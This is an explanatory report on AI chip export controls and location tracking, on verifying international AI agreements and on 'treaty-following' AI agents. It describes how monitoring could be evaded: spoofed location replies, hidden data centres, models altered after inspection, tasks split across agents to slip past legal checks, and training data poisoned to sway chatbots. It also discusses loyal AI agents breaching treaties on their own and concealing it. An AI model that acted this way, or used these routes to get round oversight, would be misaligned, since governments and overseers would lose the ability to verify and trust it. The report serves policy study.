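In late October 2026 a scandal broke over Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling to China, and pressure for the bill grew through November. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also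 planned physical inspections after delivery.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Foster already plans a stricter measure for 2027 that would take American policy from locating chips to deciding whether they run. Advanced chips would need an operating licence, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

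### Why so few H200s reached China

Meanwhile, in December 2025, the Trump administration had agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy a better Nvidia chip, the H200. Rules issued the next month required that the American government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that the detour heightened fears in China that someone would tamper with the chips or install back doors on the way. Accepting the conditions could also look like accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. The analysis concludes that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it regards as "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure."

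By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD for Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by then. President Trump said China had chosen not to buy them because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan analysis attributes the lack of shipments to American conditions and procedures. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

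It is hard to tell how much of this was due to fear of back doors, because China also wants to support its own chip makers. They supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in the country in 2025, and a security warning about Nvidia helps them whether or not it is justified. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. Chinese buyers seem willing to take some risk with American hardware, though perhaps not for the computing they depend on most.

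### What a delayed signal can prove

A chip cannot simply report its own position, because its owner could make it lie. Location checks over a network use the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

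Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away by fibre, or 600 kilometres if the owner used a faster radio link. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds even by radio, so the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere farther away.

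The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, and the chip cannot prepare its answer before the random number arrives. A chip can therefore seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, so a slow reply proves very little about its location. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away by fibre, a range that includes part of southern China, but it could equally be next door to the landmark on a congested network.

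Precision depends on having landmarks nearby and on knowing how long the chip takes to sign. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to tell which side of a border a chip is on when it is close to the line. A timing error of only a third of a millisecond corresponds to an error of 20 miles. Nvidia's tool uses delays and other readings from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), but Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will check locations during audits.

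The test locates the key rather than the chip, so someone who extracted the key could leave a small device near the landmark to answer while the chip worked in another country. A correct reply also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any hardware. Commerce addressed that loophole with a separate rule in November 2026. The test also cannot locate a chip that is switched off, because the chip sends no reply.

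On-site audits could catch some of these tricks, but only if owners do not know when to expect them. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than random audits. With enough warning, an owner could move the evidence before the auditors arrived.

Two states could use the same timing test to support an agreement, for example one that keeps their AI chips in declared data centres. The timing would require little trust, because each state could run its own landmarks and the speed of light is the same for both. They would still have to trust the chips' manufacturer to put each key in only one chip and keep no copy. The test would not detect undeclared chips, because nobody would be sending signals to chips they did not know about.

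### Controlling a rival and making it a promise

The Chip Security Act would enforce American export policy, so the tracking it requires would work if American officials believed the results, even if China did not. The June text requires the landmark servers to be "trusted" but gives foreign governments no say in choosing them. It also exempts chips inside the United States and lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage. These features are normal for an export control, but in an agreement between rivals they would mean that one side wrote the rules, read the results and was not bound by the rules itself.

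Supporters offer buyers something in return. Cotton's original bill suggests that secure chips could allow looser export rules and larger shipments to America's partners. A customer in Malaysia might welcome tracking on those terms. China gains nothing from effective tracking, because the tracking is meant to keep chips out of China.

A commitment device is only useful if the other side believes it works. If the United States promised to limit its training runs, China would have to trust a device inside American data centres. China worried that the H20 contained an undisclosed function, but here it would worry that the promised function was missing or that the United States had secretly disabled it.

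China can protect itself against hidden tracking or shut-off functions in Nvidia chips by disconnecting the chips from outside networks, using them only for less important work or refusing to buy them. None of these measures would help if a limit on chips in the United States were faulty. In that respect, a US promise to limit its own chips would be harder for China to believe than Nvidia's denial that its chips contain such functions. But China would benefit from a device that restrained the United States, so it would have a reason to help design one. Nobody offered it that chance in the H20 dispute, so the dispute doesn't show how it would respond.

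The dispute shows that a company's assurances can guarantee little about what its chips will do later. Even if everything Nvidia said in August 2025 was true, Congress can change what Nvidia's next chips must contain, and an update can change how existing ones behave. Fleet Intelligence was optional when it appeared in December 2025, but less than a year later Nvidia announced that some foreign customers would have to use it. The software still has no shut-off function, but a Chinese official who had predicted in 2025 that optional tracking would become compulsory would have been partly right.

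### Making a chip that a rival could believe

The most obvious remedy is to publish the design. IFP argues that developers should build verification hardware in the open, so that independent researchers can look for back doors and come to trust it. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program, which runs on customers' servers, but reading that code reveals nothing about the chip beneath it. The company is unlikely to publish the chip's design, which is its most valuable secret. The design of a small guarantee processor would be easier to publish. Publication would still not show that the factory had followed the design, and an intelligence agency that found a flaw might keep it secret for its own use.

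Joint fabrication would reduce the risk of tampering at the factory. Engineers from both states could compare the production templates with the agreed design and watch the chips being made. This would be very hard to arrange for the most advanced AI chips, which are made for Nvidia in Taiwan, but a simple guarantee processor could be made with older equipment of a kind that both countries have. The engineers could not rule out a design flaw that both sides had missed. They also could not protect a chip after it left the factory, which was what worried Chinese analysts about the H200's detour.

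Either side could also pick finished chips at random and take them apart, as inspectors would with the jointly built nuclear instruments. Inspectors would strip away the chip's layers and photograph the circuits under a microscope, which destroys the sample. Sabotage can still go undetected, because a change in the chemical treatment of the silicon can alter how a transistor behaves without changing its shape. The software on the remaining chips could also be changed after the inspection.

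The last option is for each side to use its own chips, as China increasingly does. This is probably the best protection against an American back door, although a Chinese designer could still rely on foreign software or manufacturing equipment. But it does not help China make promises that other states can trust, because the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip that China had about the H20. Fitting both sides' processors to every chip would resolve those doubts, but it would also let either side stop the other's work.

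American tracking gives China another reason to replace American chips with its own. If China succeeds, Washington will lose much of its ability to track or limit Chinese computing through Nvidia, and any later agreement would have to cover chips that Chinese companies designed and made.

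## Whether a leading state could later escape a mechanism it had installed

Even if two rivals agreed on a device that both trusted when it was fitted to their chips, the state that was pulling ahead would still own its chips, control the buildings around them and have years to look for a way out, with increasingly capable AI to help. It could tamper with the chips, make new ones without the device or hide a data centre. It could wait until better algorithms let it do with a few unmonitored chips what used to take thousands. It could train a new AI system without the old one's limits, or use a permitted system to invent weapons the agreement didn't cover. It could also announce that the agreement was over.

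### What a chance of escape does to a penalty

In the model by Patell and Guest, a penalty m deters an aggressive government if V_D ≤ m, where V_D is the government's gain from domination. This assumes that the penalty is certain. If the government has a chance q of disabling it, the expected penalty falls to (1 − q)m, and the condition becomes:

V_D ≤ (1 − q)m

If domination is worth 80, as in the earlier example, a penalty of 80 is enough if it is certain to be applied. If the government has a 50 per cent chance of disabling the penalty, the penalty has to be 160, and at a 90 per cent chance it has to be 800.

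The formula also assumes that the government has to act before it knows whether its trick has worked. If it can find out first, for example by testing the trick on a few chips, a larger penalty has no deterrent effect. The government will dominate its rival if the trick works and hold back if it doesn't, so the rival has to worry about q itself. With the earlier figures, the rival tolerates a 30 per cent risk of subjugation, so if it sees a 50 per cent chance that the government will turn aggressive, it can accept a q of up to 60 per cent.

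### Six layers of verification

A rival can reduce the risk that a leading state escapes the mechanism by catching an attempt early. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check how others use AI chips. It calls them layers because each is meant to be able to verify an agreement without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
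|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chips keep signed records of what they have run. | The other side may not trust the manufacturer, and some flaws are permanent. |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner declared. | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware next to the chips. |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work. | The estimates are imprecise, so small violations could go unnoticed. |
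| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations privately, with regular chances to meet inspectors. | A state may involve only a few loyal people. |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. | Staff may lie successfully. |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted communications. | Third parties cannot easily check the findings. |

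The plan covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. To verify an agreement, inspectors have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work and that no large undeclared data centres exist. A state that wants to cheat will do so in whichever of these areas is hardest to check. Even excellent monitoring of declared data centres therefore does little to prevent cheating if inspectors can't find undeclared ones.

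Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every evasion they considered, but they expect that states could bypass the three technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate that governments could design, build and install devices outside AI chips in perhaps several months of focused work, but that new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. They judge that compliance with rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be with five years of serious effort.

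### Tampering with chips at home

The leading state keeps its chips in its own buildings and can study them for as long as it likes. A sealed enclosure like the one proposed for FlexHEG would have to withstand a government's best engineers, and commercial products give little reason to think it could. In 2025, university researchers with physical access to the machines broke Intel and AMD's protections for "confidential computing", which is meant to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. The companies replied that the products were not designed to resist such physical attacks. That limit may be acceptable to a customer who trusts a data centre's guards, but here the guards would work for the state that wanted to cheat.

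Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Some products have improved. iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than they were in the mid-2010s. But manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

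The main argument for putting the monitoring equipment outside the AI chip is that a faulty device can be replaced without discarding an expensive processor. The device still needs protection from the owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest making FlexHEG devices record when they are switched on and off, so that inspectors can ask about any gaps. They also suggest tamper-resistant cameras and inspections of randomly chosen chips.

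### Making new chips without the device

A state could leave its monitored chips untouched and build unmonitored ones. Suppose, for illustration, that its total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. A mechanism installed only on today's chips would cover 40 per cent of the total after one year, 16 per cent after two and about 6 per cent after three, even if none of those chips wore out.

If every new chip carries the device, the same growth helps the agreement, because the unmonitored older chips shrink to 6 per cent of the state's total computing power. But if the state secretly left the device out of even one new chip in ten, after three years it would have unrestricted chips with almost 1.5 times the computing power of everything it owns today.

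Inspectors would therefore have to watch the factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest proposal for this, in the form of a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would track new AI chips, monitor their use and restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. A promise of restraint would need the same tracking of chips, although it would let one state stay ahead, while the treaty is meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

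AI chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Secretly changing a chip's design would also be difficult in a normal factory. Someone with industry experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would notice by default, because a change needs several approvals and finished chips are tested for anomalies.

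Employees of a state-run factory might notice a change to the agreed design of guarantee processors and keep quiet. Aarne and Petrie would guard against this by locking the machines that make the processors to that design, so that an international representative would have to authorise any other. This protects the quality of the processors, but a state could still make AI chips without them at another factory. Inspectors would therefore also need a register of factories and important equipment, with random visits to check that the equipment was still in place.

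### Hiding a data centre

Larger data centres are harder for a state to hide. One with 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, is hard to conceal because of the building and power it needs. Intelligence agencies could probably also find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult. These are rough judgements that no one has tested against a state trying to hide a data centre.

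The MIRI treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors monitored them, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips. Governments would find the chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²².

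These limits are much lower than the scale at which violations would likely be detected. At an assumed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, 100 would take less than four months, and 1,000 would take 12 days. Someone could therefore break the ban with a data centre small enough to escape notice.

A promise of restraint is easier to check in this respect, at least at first. Baker and colleagues estimate that the most advanced AI projects used on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A project that large would be hard to hide in one place.

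The state could instead spread the work over many sites. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency, which would require inspectors to cover small data centres too. Satellite photographs would help less, but inspectors could still track each chip from the factory. Whistleblowers could also still expose a site, because hiding a data centre creates witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds one underwater to avoid satellites. It might have to hire one of the few companies with the expertise to build it, and an employee could reveal the project.

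AI may reduce the number of people who know about a violation. The published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A state with AI systems that could do most of the work of developing such models might run a secret project with far fewer people, and the leading state would reach that point first. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that training, but they would then know about the violation and might report it.

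Military data centres are a separate difficulty, because a state may have good reasons to keep their locations secret. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centres built in containers, which inspectors would check before the armed forces moved them to undisclosed places. A rival could then know what was inside without knowing where to attack. But its spies could no longer treat every hidden data centre as a violation, and would need some way to tell the inspected ones from the rest.

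### Needing fewer chips

A project that is too large to hide today may not stay too large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The following arithmetic starts with a project that needs 100,000 chips and shows what happens at that rate and at an assumed rate of six times a year:

| Years from now | Chips needed at a threefold yearly improvement | Chips needed at a sixfold yearly improvement |
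|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,700 (1/27) | 460 (1/216) |

In three years at the slower rate, or two at the faster, the project shrinks from a size that is hard to hide to one that intelligence agencies might miss. Better chips would reduce the numbers further.

Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations 7.2-fold by itself, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If a state made a discovery like that in secret, its rivals would be looking for larger data centres than the state needed.

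Scher and colleagues conclude that without limits on research, any tolerable verification system could survive only "a few years", because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They would therefore ban research that makes advanced AI more capable. They think interviews and whistleblowers could reveal violations, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a state that offers restraint to keep its lead is unlikely to accept a ban on the research that maintains that lead.

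How much a small hidden project matters depends on what the leading state would need to dominate its rival. If a fixed level of ability were enough, for example to disable the rival's nuclear weapons, a small project could eventually reach it. If the state had to overcome defences that the rival's AI kept improving, a small project would need much better algorithms than anyone else's.

### Training a successor without the guarantee

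A guarantee trained into an AI system ends when the state replaces that system (the succession problem), but a rule built into a chip still applies to any new system that runs on that chip.

Even if each system insisted on passing the guarantee to its successor, a remedy Patell and Guest discuss, the risk of losing it would grow with each generation. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, it would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving five generations and a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. AI that speeds up its own development could go through those generations quickly.

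The remedy also conflicts with ordinary safety work. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but a guarantee that lasts for generations has to resist that kind of change. The state's engineers could also train the successor without the old system's help, perhaps using another AI system that never had the guarantee.

Inspectors could catch a model that lacked the guarantee if they checked each large new model before the state used it. The chips' signed records would show what code and data had produced the model, and inspectors could then test whether it had the guarantee. The records would be more reliable than the tests, because a model may refuse every order that inspectors think of and still obey one that they don't. Baker and colleagues describe today's methods of testing models as limited.

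Altering a model after the inspection also takes much less computing power than training a new one, so it could fall below the scale the six layers are designed to detect. One possible defence is to encrypt the model's weights so that only monitored chips can run them. This might cover small jobs as well as large ones, but it would fail if the state extracted a single unencrypted copy.

### Inventing weapons the mechanism does not cover

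A state could also follow every rule about its AI and still gain a decisive advantage from what the AI discovers. Suppose that a permitted system helps oceanographers design cheap sensors for studying currents, and the navy then uses thousands of them to track a rival's missile submarines. The sensors don't need advanced AI to run, so restricting the state's AI systems would not stop the navy from using them.

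A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would also block much ordinary research, as Patell and Guest warn, and narrower rules are easy to evade. For example, an agreement could ban training large models on weapons data, but Baker and colleagues note that a small model is often enough for a specialised military task. This is probably the hardest route out of an agreement to close. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious work, and the submarine sensors might not even count as AI-enabled.

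Rivals may do better to watch the weapons than the AI. The navy in the example would have to manufacture, test and deploy the sensors, and foreign intelligence could detect each step. That could give rivals time to respond, for instance with quieter submarines or more mobile missiles on land. Monitoring works badly for cyberweapons, which, as Harack and colleagues note, states can develop and stockpile in secret.

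Nor would an invention disappear when the agreement ended. A state could comply fully for years and leave with everything its AI had discovered.

### Walking away

All of these methods except the last depend on secrecy. A state that was already strong enough could openly expel the inspectors and say that it no longer considered itself bound. Inspectors would easily detect this. Baker and colleagues would treat a refusal to cooperate as a likely sign of a violation, as in nuclear inspections.

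The outcome then depends on breakout time, the time the state needs to gain an advantage from breaking its promise. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them. Their proposed treaty leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI, and they acknowledge that this gives other states less time to react.

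Chips that enforce a rule would keep enforcing it after a state announced it was leaving the agreement, at least until engineers found a way to bypass the mechanism. The state could also switch its factories to making unrestricted chips. If its computing power again grew 2.5-fold a year, the new chips would match the computing power of its restricted ones in about nine months. A state could join an agreement to get help building those factories and then leave, which is a reason to control chip-making equipment more tightly than chips.

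Leaving a mechanism is much more dangerous if the state already has a decisive advantage. If it had accepted a cap on its AI, it would still have to build the more powerful systems, and its rivals could use that time to lift their own limits, impose sanctions or threaten an attack. If it had promised only not to use its advantage, it would already have the systems, and its rivals might have no effective response left. They might do better if they held some of the state's chips or could disable them, but a dominant state might be able to take the chips back or replace them.

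### When a few years are enough

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can indefinitely prevent the use of a fixed amount of computing power or the development of a particular ability. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand new abilities and build defences before those abilities spread. If the defences needed more time, states could also slow chip production, at considerable cost.

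A promise of restraint likewise has to last only until the rival catches up, but delay alone is not enough. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, the rising state's chance of winning a war jumps by 40 percentage points in a year, and the declining state attacks before the jump. If a mechanism postponed the jump by three years, the declining state would face the same choice in the third year. But if the declining state used the time to catch up and the jump shrank to 20 points, it would no longer have a reason to attack, because in that example only a jump of more than 25 points gives it one. Better protection for its nuclear forces could also remove the reason to attack, by making war more destructive for both sides.

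The chance of escape limits how long the rival can take to catch up. Suppose the leading state has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a secret way out. The chance that it has found one is 49 per cent after three years, 59 per cent after four and 67 per cent after five. The rival in the earlier example could accept a chance of up to 60 per cent, so it would wait if it expected to catch up within four years, but not if it expected to take five.

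A short-lived mechanism can do harm if the rival treats it as permanent. The rival might cut back its AI programme or nuclear forces, and then be weaker when the mechanism failed than if there had been no agreement. It would be safer for the rival to keep whatever it would need after such a failure, even if this made the agreement less ambitious.

Devices outside the chips might still be worth ordering after one state had begun to pull ahead, if they really took only months to prepare. New features inside the chips would take years to spread, and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so governments would have to order the features before they knew who would be ahead. Agreement may also be easiest then, because neither side would know which of them the mechanism would restrain.

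## Treaty-following AI: agents that refuse orders breaching a treaty

A chip can stop a training run that is too large, but it cannot detect whether the finished model is defending a power grid or attacking one. An AI agent that receives the order is more likely to recognize the difference because it can read what its user wants. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose building treaty rules into the agent. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. They call a treaty written for such agents an "AI-guiding treaty".

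An agent here is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and pursues a difficult goal on its own, using tools such as web search. Governments might use agents for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, military decisions and economic planning. If agents came to do much of a government's work, limits on the agents would also limit the government.

### From illegal orders to treaty breaches

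Treaty-following AI adapts an earlier proposal about domestic law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, especially when they exercise government power. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the person or body they work for.

A henchman can look law-abiding, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a police stop would harm him far more than a few minutes' delay. An agent's good behaviour in ordinary work is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it expected not to get caught.

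In one example from O'Keefe and colleagues, set in 2032, an American president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate her opponent. Under one disputed reading of a recent Supreme Court decision, nobody could prosecute her for the order, so the threat of punishment might not stop her. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that would refuse such an order.

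Treaties have the same weakness, since no court can reliably punish a powerful state. O'Keefe's earlier series of posts, also called *Law-Following AI* (2022), included one titled "Lawless AI Agents Undermine Stabilizing Agreements".

Older schemes for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each rule into code. Current AI models can read legal texts directly, so a developer could instead train an agent to follow the law in general. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the research agenda, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

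The domestic proposal would give AI agents legal duties but no rights. This would make them a new kind of legal actor, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks for existing legal analogues. The treaty version is more modest because only states would have duties under the treaty. Their agents would treat its text as a fixed limit on what they may do.

### How loyal agents weaken sincere promises

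Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that AI agents that care only about their government's interests make even an honest government's promises harder to believe. Such an agent might calculate that breaching a treaty would help its government and do it without an order, even if the government fully intended to keep the treaty. A rival that discovered the breach could not tell whether the government had ordered it, and would probably assume that it had. The government could truthfully deny ordering it, but a government that had ordered it would deny it too.

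Human officials offer some protection against deliberate breaches. Some refuse orders they find wrong, some talk to journalists, and others fear foreign sanctions or prosecution at home after a change of government. A loyal AI agent without legal limits lacks these restraints and may be better at hiding what it has done.

Experiments on delegation support part of this argument. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, people can become more dishonest when they delegate a task to an AI agent, because they can often get the agent to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. Machines were also much more likely than human agents to comply with requests to cheat. In 2021, Köbis and colleagues, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, had also described how people state the result they want and ignore how the delegate achieves it. A minister could similarly ask an AI agent how vulnerable a rival's power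 grid is and never mention breaking into it.

Experiments on individuals suggest that banning explicit orders to cheat would miss many breaches, so the agent has to check its own methods as well as its instructions. These experiments do not show how a ministry with lawyers and written procedures would behave.

### Testing an order to probe a power grid

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one way to build this check, using a reasoning model. Such a model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Imagine a treaty under which neither state may use AI agents to enter the other's electricity network or prepare to disrupt it. An intelligence officer tells an agent to find out which control systems in the rival's grid are open to attack. The check could go as follows:

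1. The agent looks for possible breaches in the goal and in its own plan. The officer has not ordered an attack, but the plan includes sending signals to the control systems to see how they respond.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers plausible readings. Studying published engineering reports is clearly allowed, and logging in with a stolen password is clearly forbidden. The signals could fall on either side.
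3. If the text does not settle the question, the agent consults other sources that the treaty recognises. Here, it finds a ruling by the treaty's tribunal that sending such signals to control systems counts as preparing to disrupt them.
4. It estimates the chance that the action is a breach and compares this with the legal risk the treaty allows. It might put the chance at 90 per cent when the limit is 5 per cent.
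5. It refuses to send the signals and offers to write a report from published sources instead.

The fourth step's limit on the risk of each action can still allow many breaches when agents act often. If a state's agents took 10,000 actions a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of being a breach, they would commit about 100 breaches a year even though every action was within a 5 per cent limit. Negotiators might therefore want to limit the total risk as well.

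A full legal analysis of every action would also be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely on quick judgements in routine cases, as people do when they obey the law without calling a lawyer. Agents could also reuse the reasoning from similar cases or consult specialised legal agents.

The officer in the example could try to get round the check by dividing the work among several agents. One would list the control systems, a second would send the signals and a third would combine the results. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent might conclude that its own part is lawful and that any breach is another agent's doing.

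The officer could also lie, for example by saying that the network belongs to their own country and needs a safety test. The agent can judge only the facts available to it, and its government controls many of those. The agent could insist on confirming who owns a network before accessing it, but that would also slow down honest defensive work.

### Writing the treaty

An AI-guiding treaty could look like any other treaty, but it could be much longer, because agents can search a long text quickly. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that it could name individual military bases, data centres or undersea cables, and include rules that would apply only if a particular technology appeared. It could also impose different obligations on each state's agents, which would suit a promise made mainly by the state that is ahead. But a longer text can contain more contradictions, and governments may not have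 the time or will to negotiate it.

The treaty also has to specify whose agents it covers. If it covered only the armed forces, a government could give the forbidden task to another department. If it covered only the government, a private company could do the work. The parties could require companies by law to use treaty-following agents, or accept responsibility for every agent operating from their territory.

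#### Who is responsible for an agent's breach

A state is responsible for a breach only if international law treats the conduct as the state's own. The main statement of the rules for deciding this is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles cover state organs and others acting under a state's instructions or control, but the drafters had people in mind. The commentary to the articles says that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group".

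Maas and Olasunkanmi think this wording is broad enough, because people still deploy, configure and instruct the agents. They oppose giving agents legal personality under international law because it would make the state's responsibility less clear. They would instead attribute an agent's conduct to the state that deploys it, since the agent depends on that state's computing power and the state can stop it. The treaty could include this rule explicitly to remove any doubt.

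A capable AI agent loyal to its government might reason that the treaty does not apply to it, because the treaty binds states and it is neither a state nor a state official. An explicit list of the agents covered would make this argument much harder to defend.

#### How an agent should read the text

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter has to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The United States never ratified the convention, but the State Department has said it regards the convention as a statement of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

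Under these rules, an interpreter also considers how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. That gives a state a reason to plant false evidence. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite studies from 2025 of a pro-Russian network called Pravda, which published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. Someone could use the same method to invent a record of how governments had interpreted a treaty. To prevent this, the parties could limit their agents to authenticated records.

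Two honest agents may still disagree about what a treaty means. Government lawyers often look for a defensible reading that favours their own side, and a government might want its agents to do the same. In the grid example, each state's agents might then consider their own signals lawful and the other side's a breach. The Vienna Convention lets states agree on special meanings for treaty terms, so the negotiators could define the disputed terms themselves.

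#### Disputes, amendments and withdrawal

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a tribunal to settle questions that the treaty's text leaves open, with agents following its rulings. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that agents had guidance before a crisis. A tribunal would keep final authority with people, but the parties might leave the treaty if its rulings strayed too far from what they had intended. The dispute over the Iranian sanctions shows what can happen when the parties have no binding way to settle whether someone has used a rule properly. A tribunal would help only if both states had agreed to accept its rulings and their agents received them.

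Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open when states should be able to withdraw from the treaty or amend it for only some of the parties. They say the agents could handle such changes as long as it was clear which version applied to their own state. But someone has to tell the agents what applies. If a government can do this alone, it can end the guarantee whenever it wants. If the agents also need the rival's signature, the rival can hold a state to a treaty that it has a legal right to leave. As a compromise, agents could keep following the treaty for, say, a year after either side gave notice, which would at least give the other side time to prepare.

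### Sovereignty in model specifications

AI developers already write documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that describe how they want their models to behave. They train the models to comply, with imperfect results. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers add respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. The United States has already pledged this respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

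Patell and Guest think the modest version would signal something about American intentions to rivals even if American officials could easily get round the specification, especially if institutional rules made the passage hard to remove. The ambitious version would guarantee that every American AI system always refused to help violate another country's sovereignty. They doubt this is technically possible and are not sure it would be desirable.

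A specification is quicker to adopt than a treaty because a developer doesn't need a foreign government's agreement, but the developer can also change it without asking. A government might order a military version with different rules. "Sovereignty" is a much broader term than "the electricity network", so an agent would have more room to interpret it. For example, it might have to decide whether helping to design economic sanctions or a foreign propaganda campaign violates another country's sovereignty.

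Publishing the specification would let rivals read the promised rules, but they would still have to check that the agents in use were following them. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published similar documents. Companies could also agree on shared limits without waiting for governments, for instance by barring their agents from corporate espionage and sabotage.

### How well models follow rules

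An agent could fail by misunderstanding the treaty, or by understanding it and not following it. The evidence on legal skill is fairly encouraging. In an experiment that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading student contest in international law. The entries received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. Judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

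In a simulated war crimes appeal, OpenAI's GPT-4o followed earlier rulings closely, and sympathetic descriptions of the defendant did not sway it. It decided more like law students than like professional judges. That might be an advantage in an agent applying a treaty, because both sides could predict its decisions more easily.

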